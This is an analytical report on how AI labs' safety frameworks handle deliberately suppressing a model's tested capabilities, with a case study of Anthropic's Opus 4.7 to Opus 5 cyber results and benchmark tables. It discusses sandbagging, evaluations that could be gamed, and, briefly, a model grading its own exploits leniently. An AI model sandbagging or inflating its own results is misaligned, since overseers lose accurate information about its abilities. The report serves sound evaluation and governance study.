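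The current text, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025, drops the pair of ratings and the levels Low and Medium. Evaluators now try to estimate everything an attacker could get out of the version OpenAI intends to deploy. They test with the strongest settings, the best available scaffolding and, if necessary, a variant that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it may also fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Filtering or unlearning can lower a score obtained this way, but training the model to refuse can't.

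In its list of changes, OpenAI explains that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". It expects to leave a capability in place and build safeguards around it. It doesn't rule out reducing capability, though, and it includes a model's inability to act autonomously among the claims that can support a safety argument.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set beforehand. If a model stays below these thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks High capability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a deep dive, which may involve expert red-teaming (specialists trying to get dangerous help from the model), laboratory studies or outside evaluators. Scores above the thresholds usually lead to more investigation. A developer that suppresses the skills measured by the automated tests may therefore also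 avoid the deeper tests that could have revealed any remaining dangerous abilities.

OpenAI's policy requires new tests for every frontier model it plans to release, for agents that substantially advance the state of the art, and for existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for example because customers can now fine-tune them. If a model was below the High threshold, versions derived from it ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This rule is sensible for ordinary models, but if the original model was below the threshold only because a capability was suppressed, fine-tuning could restore that capability in a version exempted from extra safety measures on the basis of the original model's result.

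OpenAI's framework covers sandbagging, which it defines as a model performing differently on evaluations than under real conditions. If a model sandbags, OpenAI will look for a way around the problem or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. Like the definition of a defeat device, the provision doesn't cover a model that has actually lost the skill.

In its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The framework's thresholds, called critical capability levels, are defined as the levels at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, so refusing a request does not put a model below a threshold.

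### Whether a model trained below a threshold is really below it

OpenAI's 2023 framework seemed to invite companies to lower a model's risk rating by suppressing the capability being tested, and people who read it when it came out disagreed about this practice. For example, if a model is rated High for biological weapons, the company could filter biology papers out of the training data until the rating falls to Medium. Those who approve can argue that the policy has worked, because an attacker now gets less help. They can add that some tests are hard to train against. If skilled red-teamers try to get dangerous help from the finished model and fail, that is good evidence of safety even if the fix looks improvised. Their main worry is that a much more capable model might work out the missing material from related texts, though this is more likely for theory than for practical laboratory knowledge.

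The opposing worry is that a company that keeps adjusting its models until the tests show no problem will always be working just short of danger, while the models get stronger in every other respect. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues that such a framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems. On this view, a threshold also warns of abilities that nobody tests, and training a model to stay below it removes that warning.

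The policies give this view a good deal of support. When Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024, it hoped the threshold might also give early warning of models that could automate research in other fields. Version 3.4 of its policy covers automated research in energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. OpenAI is even more explicit. It doesn't yet have rigorous tests for a model's ability to act alone over long periods, so it requires a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) as soon as the model reaches High in any tested area.

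A developer that suppressed hacking skill to stay below High could therefore avoid writing a report about a different danger. Suppressing a capability could also let a developer skip some safeguards that protect against other dangers. Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections to models that could help make known biological weapons. These protections include filters that block weapons-related conversations, which matter little if the model lacks weapons knowledge, but they also include security against theft of the weights, which protects against every misuse of a stolen model.

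In the numerical model, each side is partly right. If suppression really lowers an AI model's tested ability to 0.8, the AI model is below the threshold for that danger, and it would be odd to treat it otherwise. But if nothing carries over, its untested ability is as high as before. If both abilities are normally distributed across untouched models, with the same correlation and danger levels as before, about 62% of models with a dangerous untested ability will also be above the threshold on the tested one. As an alarm for the untested ability, the test therefore misses 38% of the dangerous models even without suppression. If developers train the tested ability below the threshold in every model that exceeds it, and nothing carries over, the test misses all of them.

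Neither side has to concede anything about the tested danger, because the two decisions can use different scores. A company can use the score after suppression to decide whether the model needs safeguards against the tested harm. It can use the score before suppression, or an estimate based on the model's general ability, to decide how much else to test and how well to protect the weights. OpenAI's 2023 framework came close to this arrangement, but its successor doesn't require the company to record the score before suppression.

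OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows how much can depend on one score, and that a developer may accept a high one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company found on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring looks for data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, a much wider range than help for human hackers. It uses roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the systems it watches. By 18 August the company had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, partly because of an earlier security incident. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given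 any model, despite its obvious incentive to find Astra less capable.

### Claude Opus 5 and the threshold for new biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report that accompanies each release, shows how a developer applies these rules when the scores are high. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the few world-class specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons.

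Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but did not claim to be certain that it did. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks in which the model plans how to acquire, design and synthesise a virus. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions that include images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, compared with an average of 0.221 for experts and 0.56 for Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model released earlier. Another test asked Opus 5 to design DNA fragments that would evade the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. It succeeded against at least one screening method for 7 of 10 viruses, short of the 10 that would have caused even low concern.

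For CB-2, Anthropic used two tests developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a measured score, but isn't told what the score represents. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Averaged over eight attempts, Opus 5 scored above the 75th percentile of these participants at both prediction and design. Its median was slightly better than Mythos 5's on both. In the other test, the model judges whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble correctly. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 under all five conditions.

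Anthropic ran the automated biology tests on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score. A developer that follows this rule can't make its model look safer by choosing a weak snapshot.

Even so, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was below the CB-2 threshold and less capable in this respect than Mythos 5. In June, its system card for Mythos 5 had placed that model below CB-2 as well, but acknowledged that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Opus 5, Anthropic relied partly on a small trial in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project. Each had to design 30 proteins that would bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle growth, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 ran twice. In one run it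 gave up on telling the two proteins apart and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other it delivered nothing and was silent for the last eight hours.

This is thin evidence for ranking the two models. If they were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, it would be the Mythos run one time in three. Anthropic notes that it hasn't done these experiments at scale, but it does have some supporting evidence. Opus 5 also got stuck checking its own work in several other tasks, and it did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on most measures in a longer version of the RNA test, in which the models could learn from eight earlier attempts.

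The trial also doesn't quite match the threshold, because CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team using the model, and the trial left the model to work alone. A human team would presumably notice if the model produced nothing for eight hours, and could tell it to stop checking and go on. The weakness is therefore at least partly a matter of elicitation, as GPT-4 Turbo's first cyber scores were. Anthropic could reply that an attacker also has to manage the model, and that even expert researchers find it hard to get the most out of one. That is a fair point about how useful the model is in practice, but it gives little reason to assume the weakness will last, since better software around the model might remove it.

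Anthropic held no expert red-teaming sessions on Opus 5 and no uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. These tests could have settled whether Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5. Anthropic said it skipped them because Opus 5 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos 5, citing the conclusion of the same chapter. The conclusion that Opus 5 is weaker thus helped justify not running the most informative tests of that conclusion. Skipping expensive tests is reasonable when a model is clearly less capable, but most of the automated scores did not indicate that Opus 5 was. Only the longer RNA test, the small trial and Anthropic's experience with the model suggested it was.

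The practical stakes were limited because Opus 5 already had the ASL-3 protections. Under version 3.4, a model above CB-2 needs protections at least as strong, extended to more kinds of use. Anthropic would also study the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them. Its recommendation for the industry at this level is much stricter and would probably require security that can withstand well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it on its own. A developer has less reason to keep a model below a threshold when crossing it would require little extra work.

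### When every new model passes the research tests

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows a different way a score can become uninformative. The company used to give each new model a set of research tasks as "rule-out" tests. A model that failed them very probably couldn't speed up AI research much, so failing was evidence of safety, but passing wasn't evidence of danger in the same way.

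Opus 5 does better than the highest human threshold on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on them for its decision. It still publishes results for one task that models haven't mastered and for those with no maximum score:

| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Highest human threshold listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 449× | 431× | 300× |
| Forecasting, error (lower is better) | 5.68 | 4.51 | below 5.3 |
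| Speeding up language-model training, easy version | 68.5× | 69.6× | above 4× |
| Speeding up language-model training, hard version | 14.2× | 8.4× | above 4× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 31.3 | 29.6 | above 12 |
| Writing a compiler for a new language, complex tests passed | 80.9% | 85.3% | 90% |

Anthropic's decision rests instead on two less formal findings. Its staff had used Opus 5 extensively before release, and in their experience it was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic also saw no sign that AI had doubled the pace of its progress, based on its own version of the capability index and internal productivity measures, most of which it keeps confidential for competitive reasons.

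In February 2026, when the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the then-current research threshold, it already acknowledged that ruling the threshold out had become harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it released Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model. Writing these reports without waiting for a model to cross a threshold is a good answer to an unreliable test, and it also removes the incentive for low scores.

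### Judgement in place of fixed scores

A fixed passing score is easy to check and easy to train towards. If a company announces that a model needs stronger safeguards above 0.80 on a certain virology task, its engineers know what number to aim for. Opus 5's score of 0.802 shows how small the difference between a notable result and an unremarkable one can be. Evaluators who use judgement can take account of a badly run test, an ability that appeared in ordinary use, or a suspicious gap between one score and the rest. For example, they could notice that a model is far worse at hacking than its programming ability would suggest, which the hacking score alone would not show, and ask why.

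Judgement also lets a developer explain away a high score. Opus 5 scored level with Mythos 5 or slightly higher on most of Anthropic's automated biology tests, but Anthropic's evaluators concluded, mainly from other evidence, that Opus 5 was weaker. They may well have been right, but an outsider can't tell what result would have changed their conclusion, because Anthropic hadn't said beforehand how it would weigh three runs of a protein-design project against the automated tests. A developer has less need to suppress a capability if it can reach the same decision by interpreting the results.

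Much therefore depends on who makes the judgement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report, and the board and an independent trust receive it. At OpenAI, the company's leadership can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. Anthropic also shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. This is a real check because these employees know how the company trained the model and would probably have heard about any suppression.

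Outside review is more limited. Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed externally if it covers a model above the automated research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a model it judges to be below the threshold doesn't require a review. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still depend largely on what the company says about itself. It also thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow.

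OpenAI has been moving towards safeguards that depend less on a model's score for a single dangerous skill. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out protections for every stage, from sealed test environments during research to monitoring inside the company and blocking misuse after release.

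A related proposal would base limits on a measure of general ability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's leaders want the industry to agree on capability limits that a developer may pass only after showing its safeguards are adequate. They would set the limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other evaluations. Suppressing one subject barely changes perplexity, so the limit would still apply to a model with one skill removed. For example, if texts on dangerous biology make up 0.1% of the test material and a model's average prediction error on them rises by a full natural-log unit, its overall perplexity rises by only about 0.1%.

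For the same reason, perplexity can't show whether the dangerous knowledge is there. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity values are also hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

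### Clearing a model by comparison with an earlier one

Anthropic's case for Opus 5 was largely a relative assessment, in which a developer clears a model because it appears no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. A developer that releases a new model every month or two can't run a full set of human trials on each, but it can rely on an old model's results if the new model is worse at everything relevant.

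Relative assessment works best when models rank in the same order on every task, as they would if the general capability factor explained all the differences between them. But Opus 5 is ahead of Mythos 5 on three of the research tasks in the table and behind on three. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's capability index, the highest the company had measured, and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. That difference is well within the margin of error, but Opus 5 was clearly worse at exploiting software flaws, a skill Anthropic had not trained it for.

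Suppose an earlier model scores 1.5 on the tested ability, which gives it an expected 1.2 on the untested one. A new, generally stronger model would score 2.0, but its developer suppresses the tested ability to 1.4, so the new model looks slightly safer than the old one. Its expected untested ability is 1.6 with no carry-over and 1.36 with a carry-over of 0.4, both higher than the old model's 1.2. It drops to 1.2 or below only if the carry-over is at least two thirds.

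Uneven training can cause the same error without any suppression. If an older and a newer model, neither of them suppressed, have equal scores on the tested ability, and that ability has a correlation of 0.8 with an untested one, there is still a 28% chance that the newer model is better at the untested ability by more than half a standard deviation. This assumes that the two models vary independently. Successive models from one company are probably more alike than that, as long as the company keeps training them in the same way.

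Small differences can also add up. A gain of 0.8 points on the index is too small to tell from noise, but ten such gains in a row would total 8 points, and each new model might look no more capable than the one before. Anthropic's rule offers some protection because the company compares a new model with all those it has analysed, and it has to assess the remaining danger in absolute terms in its regular Risk Reports. The protection is weaker if each report relies on the previous comparison and the last full trial with human participants was long ago.

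A relative assessment is most reliable when the developer compares many skills, including some it did not plan to test, and knows of no difference in training that would favour one model on the tests. It is much less informative about a model whose developer has deliberately suppressed the skill being compared.

### What the law adds

Laws and regulatory codes now cover some of these practices. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI has a comparable document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It covers a broader range of risks than the Preparedness Framework, from which OpenAI removed persuasion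 in 2025.

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an outside audit, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban might apply to a company that advertised a low score and concealed that it had trained the model to get it.

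The EU's code, published in July 2025, requires more. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must test their most capable models themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. Independent testing isn't required if a company can't find suitable evaluators, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. To qualify for the second exception, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of no other difference that would be likely to increase the risk. Suppressing a tested skill could help a model meet the first of these conditions, but whether it met the second would depend on what the company knew about the skills it had not tested.

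## Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5: cyber skill held back while general ability rose

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic released three Claude Opus models, each generally more capable than the last, and held back the hacking skill of at least two of them. It disclosed this and published cyber scores for all three, so outsiders can compare changes in the hacking scores with changes in the models' other abilities. They can't see what the models would have scored if Anthropic had not intervened.

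### From reducing the skill to leaving it untrained

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software security flaws. Anthropic limited its release and planned to test new cyber safeguards on weaker models first. The first of these models was Opus 4.7, which came out on 16 April, according to Bathgate in *We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities*.

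Anthropic's announcement described Opus 4.7 as less advanced than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks and added that during training the company had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". Reducing a capability differentially means lowering it while leaving the others alone. The word "experimented" leaves open whether the efforts worked. The announcement gave no other details of the method, and the newsletter Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* also noted the lack of technical detail. Anthropic might have filtered the training data, skipped practice on cyber tasks or trained the skill down afterwards.

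Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May. In the cyber chapter of its system card, Anthropic compared the model with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview but did not mention reducing its cyber skill or avoiding cyber training. Anthropic returned to such language with Sonnet 5, which was from a cheaper line and released between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It described Sonnet 5 as not optimised for cyber capabilities and attributed any cyber skill the model had to its general abilities.

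Anthropic was most explicit about Opus 5, released on 24 July. The company wrote that it "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks". The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented the model's weakness at exploiting flaws as deliberate.

Leaving a skill untrained is a milder step than reducing it. Anthropic did not claim to have removed security texts or code from Opus 5's training data, and the data included synthetic material generated by other models. So Opus 5 could still have learned a lot about hacking without exercises designed to teach it.

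### What Anthropic could sell as a result

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a limited group but sold Opus 4.7 to anyone, through its own products and three large cloud platforms, at the same price as Opus 4.6. Selling Opus 4.7 also let Anthropic test its new cyber filters on real customers, which it said would help it work towards a broad release of models like Mythos.

The advantage was more direct with Opus 5. Anthropic was already selling Fable 5, the same model as Mythos 5 but with stricter blocking of risky requests. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5 and that its filters triggered 85% less often. Filters that stop fewer harmless requests are valuable to a company whose customers are mostly programmers, because ordinary debugging can look like an attack.

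The filters for Opus 5 work in two stages. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation, and a second model examines whatever the detector flags and decides whether to block it. Anthropic let all customers use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, which mainly helps people fix their own programs. It continued to block searches for flaws in compiled programs, penetration testing and writing exploits (programs or inputs that use a flaw to do something the software should prevent). Security professionals could apply for exemptions.

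On 1 September Anthropic extended the permission to search source code to Fable 5.1, whose underlying model had the strongest cyber skills of any it had released. The permission therefore did not depend entirely on Opus 5 being worse at hacking. But Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of those skills, and its filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. A developer in this position blocks customers more often when its model is better at hacking, even if no rule forbids the release.

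Anthropic had commercial and safety reasons to keep cyber skill low, but a low score did not let it avoid any requirement of its own policy, which has no formal threshold for that skill. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi complained that the company had still not added cyber to its list of risks after Mythos Preview.

### Opus 4.7 beside the model before it

If the efforts on Opus 4.7 succeeded, its cyber scores should lag behind its general improvement over Opus 4.6. Anthropic used three tests. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions. In CyberGym, the model has to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from general descriptions. In the third test, the model has to turn crashes that an earlier Claude model found in Firefox 147 into a working exploit, with partial credit for an intermediate stage. The target is Firefox's JavaScript engine without some of the browser's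 usual defences, and Mozilla has since fixed the flaws. thezvi took the scores below from the system card.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
| Firefox 147, partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% | not given |

The first two rows are consistent with a successful reduction in cyber skill. Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at difficult programming, yet its scores on Cybench and CyberGym did not rise. The last row doesn't fit, because partial successes against Firefox doubled, so Anthropic's intervention did not stop Opus 4.7 from getting further into that task than Opus 4.6.

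Even the flat scores are weak evidence. Cybench had almost no room left for improvement. The CyberGym drop was only 0.7 points across 1,507 tasks, which could easily be chance, and Opus 4.7 also lost 4.4 points on BrowseComp, which tests web research, a skill Anthropic had no reason to suppress. Changes in how Anthropic ran the tests are a bigger problem. hugobowne, summarizing the Mythos Preview system card in *Section 3*, gives Opus 4.6 a CyberGym score of 67%, so the same model's score rose 7 points between two cards published within weeks of each other. Measured against 67%, Opus 4.7 would look like a solid improvement. The Firefox figures also vary. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic put Opus 4.7's rate of at least partial success at 35.2%, ten points below the figure thezvi reports.

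In an outside test, Opus 4.7 scored well below the leading models but close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. According to the blog monkfrom.earth, it solved 48.6% of the expert cyber tasks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%. Opus 4.7 could have scored this way because strong cyber skills were heavily suppressed, or because its skills were weaker to begin with and weren't suppressed at all.

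Six weeks later Opus 4.8, tested without filters, scored 78.8% on CyberGym and produced full Firefox exploits in 8.8% of attempts, up from 1.2%. With its filters on, it reproduced only 1.0% of the CyberGym flaws and made no progress on Firefox. The filters hid nearly all of the model's skill but removed none of it, so the comparisons below all use results with the filters off.

### The tests of Opus 5

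For Opus 5, Anthropic dropped CyberGym because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score. It relied on five other tests, which more clearly separate finding a flaw from exploiting it.

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws, all since fixed, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and has to build an exploit. A program checks how far it got and awards up to 16 capability flags, one for each step it achieves. The steps range from triggering the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which means making the machine run any program the attacker likes. Each model made five attempts per flaw in a plain version of the test and five in a version that prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early.

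Opus 5 averaged 10.14 flags in the version with prompting, compared with 10.80 for Mythos 5 and 5.56 for Opus 4.8. In 410 attempts per model across both versions, Mythos 5 produced 132 complete exploits (32%), Opus 5 produced 99 (24%) and Opus 4.8 produced 2 (0.5%). These counts include repeated successes against the same flaw.

The OSS-Fuzz test, which Anthropic developed, is less guided. It has about 830 starting points across 228 open-source projects. From each one, the model must find a flaw without hints and then exploit it. Grades run from 0.2 for causing a memory error to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next. Opus 5 had some success on 79.4% of the targets, Mythos 5 on 80% and Opus 4.8 on 38.5%. Opus 5 reached the top grade on 4 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 4.8 on none.

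In the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 131 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 221. Including partial successes, the totals were 218 and 225. Of the attempts that got at least partway, Mythos 5 finished almost all, Opus 5 finished 60%, and Opus 4.8 finished 13%. The test supplies the crashes, so partial credit measures the first stage of exploitation, although Anthropic takes the result as more evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. The evidence for equal bug finding comes from OSS-Fuzz.

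The next table shows these results alongside earlier ones. Small differences across the table mean little, because Anthropic ran ExploitBench with three attempts per flaw for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and the bottom row comes from two separate calculations of Anthropic's capability index.

| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, mean flags (of 16) | 3.66 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 9.90 | 10.80 |
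| ExploitBench, complete exploits | – | 2 | 99 | – | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz, any success | – | 38.5% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, top grade | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, any success | 35.2% | 68.8% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, full exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| Anthropic's capability index | 154.1 | 155.5 | 162.1 | 158.3 | 161.3 |

ExploitGym is a larger public benchmark with 869 real flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model receives the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to gain access to a secret it isn't allowed to read. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours per target, but thezvi points out that it fell behind when they had six. Each model judged for itself whether its exploits used the intended flaw, so a model that judged leniently could have raised its own count.

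CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a whole operation with many dependent stages. On the nine challenges Anthropic used, Opus 5 scored 33.7%, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5 and 24.4% for Opus 4.8.

AISI got different results in its own tests of early Opus 5 snapshots on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range requires a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Opus 5 completed it in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview in an earlier round.

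No model has completed the second range, a similar network with basic security measures. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any other model, though on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On the third range, an industrial control system, it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have solved it. AISI judged the three models to be similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once they have access. It cautioned that the ranges have no human defenders to act on alarms.

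The ranges contain weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Taking advantage of these probably depends more on patience and general knowledge of computer systems than on the skill to write a new exploit for a browser engine. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is therefore mostly in writing new exploits, and a score for that skill alone would have made Opus 5 look less dangerous on a company network than AISI found it to be.

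### Equal general scores, unequal exploitation

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were about level on Anthropic's capability index, scoring 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) respectively.

If the general capability factor alone determined cyber scores, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would also have scored about equally on the cyber tests. Opus 5 closed 99% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz, but it closed less of the gap on the other measures: 87% in ExploitBench flags, 75% in complete ExploitBench exploits, 55% in full Firefox exploits, 41% in CyScenarioBench and 31% in top grades on OSS-Fuzz. The last figure rests on only 4 successes for Opus 5 against 13 for Mythos 5, a split that two equally good models would produce about one time in twenty. But in 250 attempts each, Opus 5 produced 131 full Firefox exploits and Mythos 5 produced 221, which leaves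 little doubt that Opus 5 was weaker at finishing an exploit.

Its scores on the automated biology tests did not lag in the same way. An estimate of those scores based on its full Firefox exploits would have been clearly too low. In the numerical model, a carry-over near zero from exploit writing to biology would produce this pattern. The pattern isn't a measurement of carry-over, however, because that requires comparing the same model with and without the intervention.

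R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* noted a similar mismatch earlier in the series. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview were 2.8 index points apart, and their rates of full Firefox exploits were 8.8% and 70.8%. The article called the general gap modest and the cyber gap vast. But when success on a task follows a steep S-shaped curve as general ability rises, a few index points are enough to explain a vast gap in exploits without any suppression, so the comparison is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks.

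The same explanation could apply to Opus 5 and Mythos 5 if the index is wrong about them. Mythos 5 could actually be as much as five points ahead, judging from the two intervals and assuming independent errors. But a difference that large should also have shown up in bug finding, biology and the research tasks, where the two models were close, so index error is probably not the main explanation for the gap in exploitation.

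### Why 2 exploits became 99

Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits on ExploitBench, and eight weeks later Opus 5 produced 99. If Anthropic's description of the training is right, the increase came from general progress in programming and in working through long tasks, not from training Opus 5 to produce exploits.

The underlying change was smaller than the fiftyfold increase suggests, because a complete exploit needs every stage to succeed. If an exploit had six independent, equally difficult stages, an overall success rate of 0.5% would mean about 41% per stage, and 24% would mean about 79%. The average number of flags, which gives credit for partial progress, did not quite double. Opus 4.8's 2 exploits made the skill look almost absent, although the model could already do a good part of the work.

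These results weaken the case for containing a dangerous skill by not training it. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview because of its cyber skills. By July, an Opus model without deliberate cyber training had slightly overtaken Mythos Preview on average ExploitBench flags and on bug finding, though it still produced fewer full exploits of Firefox. On some measures, then, leaving the skill untrained delayed it by less than four months.

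AISI had reached a similar view based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvement in areas such as programming and autonomy. If exploit writing improves with general ability whether or not a developer trains it, then not training it won't keep the score low for long as the model's other abilities grow. This makes the tested skill harder to hold back, but it also restores some of the score's value as a warning.

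A developer that actively trains the skill down might do better. Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's only disclosed attempt, and the rate of full Firefox exploits rose sevenfold from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, while the index rose by only 1.4 points. Perhaps Anthropic had stopped trying to reduce the skill, or perhaps the model had reached a level of general ability at which the exploit rate climbs steeply. The recovery was not uniform, since Opus 4.7 had done slightly better than Opus 4.8 at the upper end of OSS-Fuzz, reaching a grade of 0.8 on three targets.

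### Other reasons for the gap

Anthropic never published scores for an Opus 4.7 without the reduction or an Opus 5 with cyber training, so readers can only infer the effect of its choices. The models also differ in other ways that could affect their scores.

In his commentary on Opus 5, thezvi accepts that avoiding cyber training partly explains its weaker exploits, but he suspects that model size was also important. He thinks a bigger model gains more on the most complex and dangerous tasks than on everyday ones. That effect would produce the observed pattern with or without any decision about cyber training.

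Another possible explanation is that Opus 5 tends to get stuck checking its own work on long tasks, as it did in the protein-design trial. This could explain why it fell behind on ExploitGym when both models had more time. But Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, which also require long chains of actions, and that counts against this explanation. Giving up early was not the main problem either, since prompting Opus 5 to keep going on ExploitBench raised its average only from 9.62 to 10.14 flags.

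If the shortfall comes from missing practice, further training on cyber tasks might remove it quickly. None of the published tests tried this, so the scores don't show whether the model is far from having the skill or needs only a little more practice.

None of this suggests that Anthropic gamed a test. It announced the reduction in Opus 4.7 and the lack of cyber training in Opus 5, ran the tests without filters, and published results that made Opus 5 look much more dangerous than its predecessor. It also reported finding no sign that Opus 5 deliberately underperformed. The same scores would be much more misleading from a developer that hadn't disclosed its training choices.

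### Whether the practice continued

In July thezvi predicted that staying at Opus size and not training on cyber "won't work for long". On 1 September Mythos 5.1 still substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests Anthropic reported. But Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, matched or beat both models on every cyber test in its system card, according to Anthropic. The company saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, and applied the same blocking policy as for Opus 5 with a temporarily wider margin.

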